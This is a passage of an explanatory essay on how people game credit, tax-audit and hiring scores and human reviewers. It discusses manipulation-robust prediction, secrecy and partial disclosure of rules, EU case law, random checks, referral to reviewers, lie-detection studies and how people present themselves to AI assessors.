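| Texts sent | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 27 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 18 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 2 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The weights are in cents per action, and a negative weight means people earned more by texting less. The robust rule cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters but the weight on calls by only 13%. Removing every easily gamed input would have discarded useful information, and it did worse than the robust method in simulations.

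In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a high income, or one of several other characteristics. Some participants learned only which characteristic the app was guessing. Others also saw the exact formula and could use a calculator to see how much different behaviour would earn them. This let Björkegren and colleagues measure how much accuracy a rule loses when the people it rates know how it works.

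Averaged over all the characteristics, the standard rules' typical error in the weekly payment was $3.78 when the rules were secret and $4.64, or 23% higher, when participants saw them. The robust rules' error when participants saw them was $4.13, only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rules. Even in secret, the robust rules were slightly more accurate than the standard ones, with an error of $3.71, so disclosing them raised their error by about 11%.

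These estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 percentage points for the 23% and 4.2 for the 9.3%. Among the rules that participants saw, the robust ones were significantly more accurate on average, but the difference for income alone could easily be due to chance. The figures have also changed as the researchers revised their analysis. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, a 2020 version, gave 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) gave 17% and 6%. In every version, disclosure reduces performance less than half as much for the robust rules as for the standard ones.

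The experiment may be a poor guide to how much accuracy a real lender would lose. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, so even without gaming, paying everybody the same amount would have been almost as accurate as using the formula. Participants also had only a week to respond to each rule, and nobody sold them advice. The formulas used no more than three inputs, whereas a lender's formula may have hundreds.

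The method seems to work without precise measurements. The researchers' model predicted that the standard rules' error would rise to $7.78 when participants saw them, far more than the actual $4.64. In an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that would encourage a lot of gaming, and doesn't have to predict the exact amount.

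They also asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. One worker said that at two cents a second, he or she would phone a friend and leave the line open all day. In simulations of the income rule, weights that allowed for these guesses reduced the predicted error from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for weights from the experiment. For a rule that predicted intelligence, allowing for the guesses made practically no difference. The income result suggests that human judgment can be used to tell the designer of a score which inputs people will game.

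The experiment had no human judge, so it can't show whether a loan officer with the same phone records would have noticed people changing their behaviour. It does show that a fixed, public rule can lose much less accuracy to gaming when its designer prepares for it. Advocates of discretion need to compare officials with this kind of score, since a naive score is much easier to beat.

Retraining was less reliable in simulations that used the costs Björkegren and colleagues measured in Kenya. A retrained score came close to the robust one after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but the score for intelligence eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

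A lender that adopts a robust rule also has to resist adjusting it to fit new data. An analyst who applies a standard method to data from people responding to the robust rule may well find other weights that fit better. But if the lender adopts those weights, people will respond to them and the improvement may disappear. Frankel and Kartik's official faces the same temptation when she sees that a weight of 0.74 would be more accurate than the 0.59 she announced.

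### When a cleaner score increases gaming

An organisation can also try to make a score harder to game, for instance by checking an input against other records. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that this can increase gaming when the score determines a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan.

Suppose an hour of gaming adds 4 points to a borrower's score, and the lender takes $10 a year off her interest for each point. The hour saves her $40 a year. The lender then revises the score so that an hour of gaming adds only 3 points. Because it now trusts the score more, it takes off $15 a year for each point. The hour now saves her $45 a year, so she has more reason to game the score.

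In Gans and Kominers's model, partly cleaning the score has this effect when most of the variation in the score comes from differences in gaming. The lender's trust in the score then rises faster than the opportunity to game it falls. The increase comes from the lender's adaptation. If the lender had kept the discount at $10 a point, the hour would have been worth only $30.

The effect disappears when people compete for a fixed number of places. If an agency has 1,000 grants for the applicants with the highest scores, the same people receive them however much the agency trusts the score. Gans and Kominers find that average gaming then falls steadily as the score becomes cleaner. They add that gaming sometimes helps to sort people correctly, depending on how the rewards rise with rank, so a perfectly clean score is not always best. But an agency that only wants less gaming can safely clean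 up a score that it uses for ranking. A lender that sets interest rates by score should first estimate how much more it will rely on the cleaner score.

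## Secrecy, random checks and referral to a person

An organisation can make a score as hard to predict as an official by keeping it secret or by leaving part of the result to chance. It can also let the score decide the clear cases and refer only the doubtful ones to a person.

### The secret formula behind American tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses many of the tax returns it audits with a score called the Discriminant Function, or DIF. According to *Examination/EP-EO/Appeals*, an IRS document archived in 2004, a computer gives weights to certain characteristics of each return, adds up the weights and ranks the returns by score. Auditors then ask for the highest-scoring ones. The IRS derived the weights from a programme of research audits.

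The tax rules are public, and the IRS hides only how it decides whom to check. A taxpayer cannot learn even her own score. The IRS's *4.2.5 Disclosure of Official Information* (2025), a chapter of its staff manual, requires an examiner who gives a taxpayer a copy of her file to first remove any number or blank space that follows the term DIF, even if the number is zero. A single score reveals little about the formula, but a tax adviser could learn a lot from the scores of many clients. If the formula were a weighted sum with 20 weights, the adviser could work out every weight from 20 sufficiently different returns and their scores.

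The main legal basis for this secrecy is the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 6103*, under which no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. In a 2019 email, an IRS lawyer applied this to an individual's score as well as to the formula. The Freedom of Information Act also lets agencies withhold investigation guidelines if releasing them could help people get around the law. The IRS relied on both laws in a federal case published by FindLaw.

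The secrecy is only partial. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in 1999 that a 1998 law required the IRS to explain to taxpayers why it selects returns for audit. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, checked how staff had handled requests for records in fiscal 2020 and found that in some cases they had wrongly blacked out the reason codes that go with DIF scores. The law evidently protects the score more strongly than the reasons.

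Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a weak formula. In a 2020 report, TIGTA examined 1,142 audited returns with combined losses of at least $100,000. The audits produced an average of $53,183 in extra tax, a higher average than seven of the ten audit strategies in the IRS's small-business division. Earlier projects had also found returns of this type more productive to audit than those DIF selected, yet the division still chose most of its audits with DIF. TIGTA could discover this because it had access to audit results that taxpayers cannot see. More of the IRS's methods may now be hidden. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, 65 of which were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research.

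It is hard to estimate how much tax the secrecy saves because the IRS has never published the formula, so there is no earlier period to compare with.

### Whether gaming justifies secrecy

Enforcement agencies usually argue that any disclosure helps the people they are trying to catch. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects examples. An FBI official told a court that discussing the bureau's phone-tracking equipment could lead suspects to develop countermeasures and "completely disarm" this kind of surveillance. The argument for keeping tax audit criteria secret is that people who learn they don't fit them will cheat more, because they know they are safe. A computer is thought to be especially vulnerable because it keeps applying the same procedure, whereas a person may change hers. At least one American judge has accepted that taxpayers who knew their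 DIF scores might lower them to avoid an audit.

Cofone and Strandburg think agencies and companies overstate this danger. Suppose the police look for drug couriers among passengers who buy plane tickets with cash at the last minute. A courier who learns this could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but the card leaves a record, and her suppliers may not know that far ahead when the drugs will be ready. Paying cash at the last minute gives her away because it is useful to her business, which also makes it hard to give up.

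They also object to treating disclosure as all or nothing. A lender can list its inputs without revealing their weights, which leaves applicants to guess which changes would help and whether they would have to make several together. Applicants can already guess that some inputs, such as income, matter because the lender asks about them. Organisations may also have other reasons for secrecy, such as hiding bias or a poor formula. When Consumers Union, an American consumer group, tried to see several insurers' scoring models, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality was in the public interest.

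This is a good argument against blanket secrecy, but Cofone and Strandburg reason about how people could behave without measuring it. They expect false information to be a minor problem, partly because a decision-maker can use records from third parties. Yet much of the gaming researchers have since documented consists of false information, such as debts that loan officers left out and televisions that Indonesian families hid. Their narrower point holds up better, because the Indonesian families reacted to the interviewers' questions alone, so publishing the list of inputs might have changed little.

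The evidence on publishing the weights is less reassuring. In Kenya, showing people the exact formula raised the error of standard rules by about 23%, and in Colombia false poverty scores multiplied after the formula reached local officials. An audit formula is probably more vulnerable to gaming than either, because evaders can save large sums, file every year, and can pay advisers who see many returns. The IRS therefore has a reasonable case for hiding its weights, but a much weaker one for hiding the general reasons for an audit after it has begun.

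### When hiding a rule backfires

Even a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy can lose by hiding her rule, although secrecy works when nobody has any idea where the cutoff is. In the earlier loan example, there is one applicant at each score, and those with a true score of 60 or more deserve a loan. A loan is worth 10 to an applicant, and each added point costs 1. If applicants know nothing about the cutoff, none of them adds points, and the lender makes no mistakes with a secret cutoff of 60, compared with ten if she publishes it.

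But suppose the lender has secretly raised its cutoff to 70 to allow for gaming, while applicants believe it is still 60. Those from 50 to 59 move up to 60, and those from 60 to 69 see no need to do anything. The lender refuses both groups, including ten applicants who deserve a loan. If it had announced the cutoff of 70, exactly those ten would have added the points they needed, and the lender would have made no mistakes.

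Ghalme and colleagues (2021) call this difference the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error when the rule is hidden − error when the rule is public.

In the first case, the lender makes no mistakes with a secret rule and 10 with a published one, so the price of opacity is −10 and secrecy helps. In the second, those numbers are reversed and the price is 10. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing that secrecy can increase mistakes in strategic classification. This can happen when a lender designs its rule for people who will respond to it, because qualified applicants then need to know what to do.

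People who cannot see a rule usually learn about it from past decisions, and some have better access to these than others. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier research in which people see only the results of others like themselves, so groups have different information and so different chances of success. A secret score may therefore favour an applicant whose friends have all been given loans.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a decision-maker who is still learning which rule works. Applicants arrive one at a time, and she can change the rule after each. If she hides the current rule, applicants respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules, in which the latest has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. With γ close to 0, they remember only the last rule, and with γ close to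 1, nearly all of them.

Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the rule can multiply the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) in some circumstances and by about k in others. Here γ is higher when applicants remember more old rules, and k is the largest number of different true records that people could alter to look like the same record. The first factor is 10 when γ = 0.9. It grows with memory because applicants who remember many old rules take longer to notice a new one.

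The factor k arises because a hidden rule makes refusals less informative. If the rule is public, an applicant whom it refuses had no way of passing, so she had no reason to alter her record and the decision-maker sees the true one. If the rule is hidden, a refused applicant may have altered her record in the wrong direction, so the decision-maker can't tell which of k possible records she started with and learns less from each mistake.

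These worst-case results assume that applicants arrive in the order that causes the most trouble, so they don't predict how much a real lender would lose. They also apply only when the decision-maker has to learn the rule. Shao and colleagues assume that a perfect rule exists, and someone who already knew it and always used it would make no mistakes, whether or not she revealed it. The results still pose a problem for one common defence of discretion, because an official who adjusts her habits from case to case and never explains them is in much the same position as the decision-maker who hides her rule.

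### Telling people part of the rule

A lender can also reveal something true but incomplete. Cohen and colleagues give the examples of a technology company that tells job candidates which topics will come up in an interview, and a lender that says it ignores collateral. In their model, people start with beliefs about which rules are possible. The decision-maker announces a shorter list of rules that must include the real one, and people then do whatever seems best given the list.

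Their simplest example has two kinds of applicant. Two thirds have record A and deserve approval, and one third have record B and don't. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and making record B look like A costs 0.75. If the decision-maker announces that she approves only A, every B applicant imitates it, and the decision-maker gets only two thirds of cases right. If she instead announces that she approves one of the two records, but not which, a B applicant thinks she has a 50% chance of approval with either record. She therefore has no reason to imitate A, and the decision-maker gets every case right.

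Saying nothing at all would have worked equally well in this example, because B applicants would still have had no reason to move. But partial disclosure can beat both silence and openness. Suppose that the lender in the loan example is stuck with a cutoff of 65:

- If it publishes the cutoff, applicants from 55 to 64 all reach it, and the lender wrongly approves five people.
- If it says nothing and applicants think that the cutoff could be anywhere from 1 to 100, one more point raises their chance by 1%. This is worth 0.1 and costs 1, so nobody moves, and the lender wrongly refuses the five applicants from 60 to 64.
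- If it says that the cutoff is either 59 or 65, and applicants think the two equally likely, it makes no mistakes.

In the last case, an applicant at 62 already has a 50% chance of approval, and paying 3 to reach 65 makes approval certain, a gain worth 5. An applicant at 57 expects to do better by paying 2 to reach 59 than by paying 8 to reach 65, and the lender refuses her. The announcement gives qualified applicants enough information to pass but leads unqualified ones to aim for a score that fails.

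This is unlikely to work for long, since everybody would learn from the first refusals at 59 that the real cutoff is 65. It also leads the applicants from 54 to 58 to waste a total of 15 on scores that the lender knows it will refuse, which a public agency could hardly defend. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best information to reveal is NP-hard if people's beliefs can take any form, although they give efficient methods for some simple cases.

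### European limits on secret scores

European lenders and agencies cannot freely decide how much to reveal. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions that significantly affect them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, that producing a score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bureau can therefore owe people this information even when a lender makes the final decision.

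On 27 February 2025, the Court explained what the duty involves. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear and concise explanation of how the bureau had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. If the bureau believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest against the bureau's. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

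The most important part of the ruling for gaming may be the Court's suggestion that, to explain a score, it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A refused borrower might learn that she would have passed with €2,000 less debt. This keeps the formula secret but tells her exactly what to change. She may then pay off the debt or leave it off her next application, so the lender has more reason to check the inputs it explains this way.

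Governments have more room for secrecy, because the regulation allows national laws to restrict these rights for purposes such as taxation. The Dutch government still lost a case about SyRI, a system that combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour to them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because outsiders could not check the model for errors or discrimination and people did not automatically learn that the system had flagged them. The court did not decide how much gaming disclosure would have caused, or require every fraud model to be public.

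SCHUFA has since gone further than the Court required. In 2026 it introduced a score of 100 to 999 points based on twelve published inputs, so that people can add up their own points. The inputs include missed payments, recent applications for credit, and the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card. People can't quickly create an old account, but they can easily keep one open or put off applying for a new card. No published study appears to have measured gaming of the new score, and a useful study would have to wait until enough of the borrowers rated under it had repaid or defaulted.

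### Random checks and blurred cutoffs

Chance can make a rule hard to exploit even when everybody knows it. Suppose a tax authority audits every return with a score above 80 and no others. An evader who hides income and keeps her score at 79 saves $3,000 in tax without any risk. Now the authority also audits 5% of the returns below the cutoff at random, and anyone it catches has to pay the tax plus a fine of $3,000. Her expected gain falls to

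0.95 × $3,000 − 0.05 × $3,000 = $2,700.

This is a drop of only 10%. To remove the gain, the authority would have to audit half of these returns or raise the fine to $57,000. A few random audits are therefore a weak deterrent unless penalties are severe. They are more useful for showing the authority what evaders below the cutoff look like, so that it can correct its formula.

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines a different use of chance. An employee has two tasks and knows better than her employer which one is easier for her. If she knows how much each task counts towards her pay, she may neglect the harder one. She spreads her effort more evenly, to protect herself, if the employer keeps her uncertain about the weights. This only works if she dislikes risk, since somebody who cared only about average pay would still put all her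 effort into the easier task. The drawback is that she bears more risk for the same total effort.

For a decision such as a loan, the lender can replace the cutoff with a chance of approval that rises gradually with the score. Suppose it refuses everyone who scores 50 or less, approves everyone who scores 70 or more, and in between adds 5 percentage points to the chance of approval for each point of score. An extra point is then worth 5% of 10, or 0.5, to the applicant and still costs 1, so nobody games the score.

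| Rule | Mistakes | Spent on gaming | Of which by qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 60 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| Cutoff at 65 | 5 | 55 | 15 |
| Cutoff at 70 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Gradual rise from 50 to 70 | 5 on average | 0 | 0 |

The gradual rule produces as many mistakes as a cutoff of 65, but nobody wastes resources on gaming it. A steeper rise would reduce the mistakes to about 2.5, but gaming becomes worthwhile again once each point adds 10 percentage points.

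Braverman and Garg (2020) prove a general version of this in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. They measure a rule by its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming, and show that the best rule may have to be random. In many cases, nobody changes anything under the best rule. But they find that the lender must again commit to the rule, because once people have stopped gaming, it would rather approve everyone above 60 and refuse everyone else.

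They suggest that making the inputs noisier may be more practical, because a lender cannot undo noise it doesn't control. In some of their examples, this improves both accuracy and fairness between groups that differ in how easily they can game the score.

A lottery is harder to defend to individuals. Two applicants with a score of 62 have the same 60% chance of approval, but if only one gets the loan, the lender can give the other no reason except bad luck. Applicants can also get around the lottery by applying repeatedly. An applicant with a score of 55 has a 25% chance each time, so with five independent attempts her chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. To prevent this, the lender would have to draw once for each person and keep the result. Random audits are easier to justify, because an honest taxpayer who is audited loses some time but should not owe more tax.

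### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Many organisations let an algorithm decide the clear cases and send the rest to a human reviewer. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, model how this affects gaming. Applicants' true scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and those with true scores above zero deserve approval. An applicant gains 1 from approval and loses γd² by changing their score by d, so nobody will change it by more than K = 1/√γ. The algorithm refers any score less than T from zero to the reviewer. It approves the remaining scores if they are zero or more and refuses them otherwise. The organisation loses 1 for each mistake and c for each referral.

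Without referrals, every unqualified applicant with a score between −K and 0 raises it to zero, and the organisation loses an average of K/4 per applicant. If the cost of a referral, c, is below 0.5 and K is below 2, the organisation does best to set T equal to K. An unqualified applicant would then have to reach K to be approved, which is too far, so she leaves her score alone. The organisation makes no mistakes, and its only loss is the cost of referrals, which averages cK/4 per applicant. With K = 1 and c = 0.3, its loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

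Gaming does not disappear, however. All the qualified applicants between 0 and K now have to raise their scores to K to avoid a referral. With K = 1, these applicants are a quarter of the total, and none of them had to raise their scores before. The organisation's loss does not include what they spend on doing so.

When gaming is easier, referrals can increase the total amount of gaming by unqualified people. With K = 3 and c below 0.5, the share of applicants who are unqualified and game falls from a half to a quarter. But each of them has to move further, so the average change across all applicants rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If gaming is easier still, with K above 4, referrals no longer reduce the organisation's loss.

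This model barely represents the person who decides referred cases. A referred applicant gets nothing, however well qualified she is, and the organisation pays a fixed sum. Referral deters gaming because, for the applicant, it is the same as refusal, so the deterrence does not depend on human judgment. Alkarmi and colleagues take the algorithm's original cutoff as given. If the organisation could raise the cutoff from 0 to K instead, qualified applicants would make the same effort to pass, unqualified ones would still find it too far to reach, and there would be no referrals to pay for.

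In practice reviewers approve some of the people they see, which gives applicants a reason to aim for a referral. Suppose the lender in the loan example approves scores of 70 or more, refuses those below 60 and refers the rest to a reviewer who judges 80% of cases correctly. An unqualified applicant who is referred has a 20% chance of a loan. That chance is worth 2, so only those at 58 and 59 add points to reach 60. The reviewer wrongly approves 0.4 of these two on average. Qualified applicants at 68 and 69 add points to reach 70 and avoid the risk of a refusal, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 1.6 of the remaining eight on average. The lender therefore makes two mistakes on average, and applicants spend only 6 on gaming.

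This is much better than a cutoff of 60, which leads to ten mistakes, and it burdens qualified people far less than a cutoff of 70. But this result depends on the reviewer being hard to fool. If unqualified applicants can learn to tell a story that convinces her 60% of the time, a referral is worth 6 to them. Everyone from 54 to 59 then adds points to get one, she wrongly approves 3.6 of them on average, and the total rises to 5.2 mistakes.

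## How human judges are manipulated

A reviewer protects a lender against gaming only if applicants find it harder to deceive her than to game the score, and only if she wants to decide correctly. Psychologists have tested how well people recognise lies, and economists have studied how bank officers respond to incentives.

### Telling lies from the truth

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combines results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who decided on the spot, without training or special aids, whether somebody was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, so they tended to believe people slightly too often.

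Suppose 20 out of 100 applicants lie about their income, and a loan officer judges them this accurately. She catches about 9 of the liars and wrongly suspects about 31 of the 80 honest applicants. Of the people she suspects, 23% are lying, barely more than the 20% she would find by picking applicants at random.

Human judges also did poorly in more recent experiments. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, people told true statements from false ones correctly 46% of the time, while an algorithm trained on a collection of such statements was right 67% of the time. But the people who made those statements made them before the algorithm existed, so they could not have learned how to beat it. If a lender used a fixed lie detector for years, applicants could game it like any other fixed score.

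Seeing the speaker doesn't seem to help people much in telling true statements from false ones. Participants in *I Told You So!* each judged four true and four false statements, and accuracy did not differ significantly between those who read a transcript, heard a recording or watched a video. However, they could not ask the speaker questions.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers whether people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few useful ones. Training could help with the first problem but not the second. People also strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59 across studies), so an honest applicant who gets flustered may do worse than a rehearsed liar.

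### Interviews and questionnaires

Most people who try to sway an official exaggerate, leave things out and say what they think she wants to hear, rather than tell outright lies. Psychologists call these efforts impression management, and the dishonest part faking.

*A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) concludes that most applicants fake at least to some degree in job interviews. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) tested whether faking works by giving people simulated interviews. The same people scored higher when told to answer as job applicants than when told to answer honestly.

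Personality questionnaires are closer to a fixed score, because the employer scores the answers by formula. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combines 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion. The average applicant therefore appeared more conscientious than about 67% of non-applicants.

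Some of this difference could be real, since conscientious people may apply for more jobs. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* combines 20 studies in which the same people answered once as applicants and once when little depended on the result. Their scores were still moderately higher as applicants.

If everybody exaggerated equally, an employer could still rank applicants correctly. But *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) finds that personality tests are consistently less valid when people take them to get a job than when less is at stake. Faking probably accounts for some of this loss. If so, the loss is an example of premise 3, that gaming makes a score less accurate.

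People can thus fake both interviews and questionnaires, and these studies do not show which is easier. An employer who replaces a questionnaire with an interview mainly changes the skill that faking requires, because applicants then have to sound convincing as well as guess which answer looks best.

### Choosing or bribing an official

Officials can decide the same case differently, whereas a score gives the same result for the same inputs, whoever enters them. An applicant may therefore gain by choosing which official decides. In courts, lawyers call this judge shopping.

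Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, asked 206 loan officers from Indian banks to judge real past applications. Officers with the same file and pay scheme often reached different decisions. An officer ten years older was about one percentage point more likely to approve a loan, and under the basic pay scheme men were about six points more likely than women to approve one. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, found that at an American bank, male officers and those who had worked there longer approved more and larger loans.

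An applicant could not gain much by looking for an older officer. But a broker who sees many decisions can learn which individuals are lenient. Suppose that a branch has five officers. Four of them approve a certain kind of unqualified applicant 10% of the time, and the fifth does so 60% of the time. If the branch assigns officers at random, the applicant's chance of a loan is 20%. If a broker sends her to the lenient officer, it is 60%. If she can try all five in turn, and each decides independently, it is

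1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 74%.

The branch can prevent most of this by assigning applicants to officers at random and recording every refusal where the other officers will see it. Refused applicants can still try another bank, as they can when a bank uses a score.

An applicant can also pay the official. Let V be what a favourable decision is worth to the applicant, L what the official would lose if her employer found out, and q the chance that it does. If both care only about money, they can agree on a bribe whenever

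V > qL.

If a loan is worth $2,000 to the applicant and the loan official values her job at $30,000, the employer has to detect more than one bribe in fifteen to deter bribery. Discretion makes bribes harder to detect, because an official who decides by judgment can always say that the applicant made a good impression.

Written rules do not prevent bribery either, as the sale of poverty cards in India shows. Officials may also favour people without being paid. Those who valued property in Dakar may have done this when they gave retired owners lower valuations.

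### Officials who gain from a high rating

An applicant has much less persuading to do if the official also benefits from approving her. The American bank that Agarwal and Ben-David studied gave its small-business loan officers considerable discretion. The officers interviewed each applicant, assigned a risk rating that could reflect their own impressions, and decided together with the branch manager. The officers received a fixed salary.

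In January 2005 the bank changed the pay of about half of its officers in New England. It cut their salaries by 20% and added a bonus based half on the amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on how quickly they decided. A merger had left the bank's branches on two different personnel systems, and the change applied only to officers in branches that used one of them, so it had nothing to do with their past performance. Loans and applications in the two groups had been similar the year before.

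The officers with bonuses made 31% more new loans, and their loans were 15% larger. The default rate rose by 24%. Yet the borrowers they approved looked no worse on paper, and the officers' own risk ratings did not change on average. Because loans that looked equally safe failed more often, Agarwal and Ben-David infer that the officers overlooked unfavourable soft information, which the researchers could not observe directly.

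This study also supports part of the case for discretion. Defaults rose when the officers' impressions were ignored, which suggests the impressions had some value, although larger loans account for some of the increase. Outside credit scores predicted defaults well for the officers on salary but stopped predicting them for the officers with bonuses. As in the mortgage market before 2008, the score had worked partly because someone was also using judgment.

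In the experiment by Cole and colleagues, officers' ratings could become too favourable without any dishonesty. The researchers randomly varied how they paid officers for each decision. Under the basic scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower had repaid, nothing for approving one that had gone bad, and 10 rupees for refusing. She could therefore expect to earn more by approving a loan than by refusing it only if she thought the chance of repayment was above 50%.

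When officers instead earned a bonus for every approval, their approval rate rose by about 8 percentage points from 71% under the basic scheme. They also rated the same loans as safer, by up to 0.16 standard deviations. Other schemes paid 50 or 100 rupees for an approved loan that the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. Officers then had nothing to lose by approving a loan, and ratings rose by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

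The ratings did not affect pay, and a loan did not need a minimum rating, so officers gained nothing by inflating them. Cole and colleagues think the officers convinced themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were good. The officers gave better marks for financial ratios as well as for the borrower's character, which is harder to measure. Hiring honest people could not have solved this, because the officers may well have believed their own ratings.

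A scheme that also penalised officers for bad loans worked better. Officers studied the files more thoroughly and were 11 percentage points less likely to approve loans that had gone bad. But when they had to wait three months for their payment, they spent much less on information about the borrower. This is a problem for real banks, which may have to wait even longer to find out whether a borrower will repay.

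Another option is to have a second official check the first one's work. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 ratings of small businesses by 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks. A formula combined financial data with the loan officer's answers to seven questions, including some about the quality of the firm's management, to produce a rating from 1 to 8. The loan officer could then override the rating. In 78% of cases, a credit officer, whose pay did not depend on the amount lent, had to approve the result.

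Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they knew somebody would review the ratings. The difference was equivalent to raising about one rating in five by a notch. The reviewers expected this, but reversed only about one in eight of the inflated ratings. They corrected about one in six of the overrides, which were easy to see, but hardly ever corrected ratings that the officer had raised through the seven questions. Experienced loan officers tended to use the questions.

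So the reviews seem to have encouraged some of the inflation they were meant to correct, and Brown and colleagues find that the reviews did not make the ratings more informative. This result depends mostly on comparing banks that required approval with banks that did not, and these may have differed in other ways. At the one bank that often used both procedures, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the officers' experience.

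### Lying to a person or a machine

If people lie less to an official than to a computer, she may receive better information even if she is bad at spotting lies. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each successful toss earned them 2 Swiss francs, or about $2. Nobody could check their reports, and the students knew that nobody would ask about them.

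With honest reports, about half of the tosses would have succeeded. If r is the share that people reported as successful, the share of unsuccessful tosses that they misreported is roughly

(r − 0.5) / 0.5.

| How students reported their tosses | Reported as successful | Implied cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a person | 54% | 8% |
| Text chat with a person | 56% | 12% |
| Call to a machine with a recorded human voice | 60% | 20% |
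| Online form | 62% | 23% |

Students cheated about three times as much on the form as when speaking to a person by phone. The recorded voice made little difference, although it belonged to one of the experimenters. Students were almost three times as likely to report eight or more successes to a machine as to a person, but equally likely to report six or seven. This suggests that they did not want a person to think they were lying, even though being suspected would have had no consequences for them.

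In a second experiment, new students chose between the phone and the form after reporting one round of tosses. About half chose each. Students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had reported in the first round. A lender that accepts applications both in branches and online may therefore find that its less honest applicants prefer the website. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could more closely check people who avoid a live employee.

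The data are from 2013 and 2014, and neither machine could hold a conversation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* describes earlier research in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar than when they were alone if it showed signs of being aware of them, even when it could not intervene. Current AI systems that ask and answer questions may therefore discourage lying more than an online form does.

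### Guessing what the assessor wants

People also change how they present themselves when they expect an AI system to assess them, though they often have little idea what it rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025), which reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, found that they stress their analytical side and play down their intuition and emotions.

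In one of these studies, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI system. They adjusted their answers for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI. If an employer had required a score above 6, the researchers' example cutoff, 27% of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment.

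The participants did not know how the AI system would assess them, but they assumed it would value analytical people. In a later study, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to consider why this assumption might be wrong, and the effect disappeared. Others had to think of a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and they then presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human assessor. When participants learned that an AI system would screen them first and a person would make the final decision, the effect was smaller but still present.

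In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 pictures and offered $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Half of the workers knew that ChatGPT would grade them, and the other half expected a human grader. Both ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption, with a maximum of 9 points.

| | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
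|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from the graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

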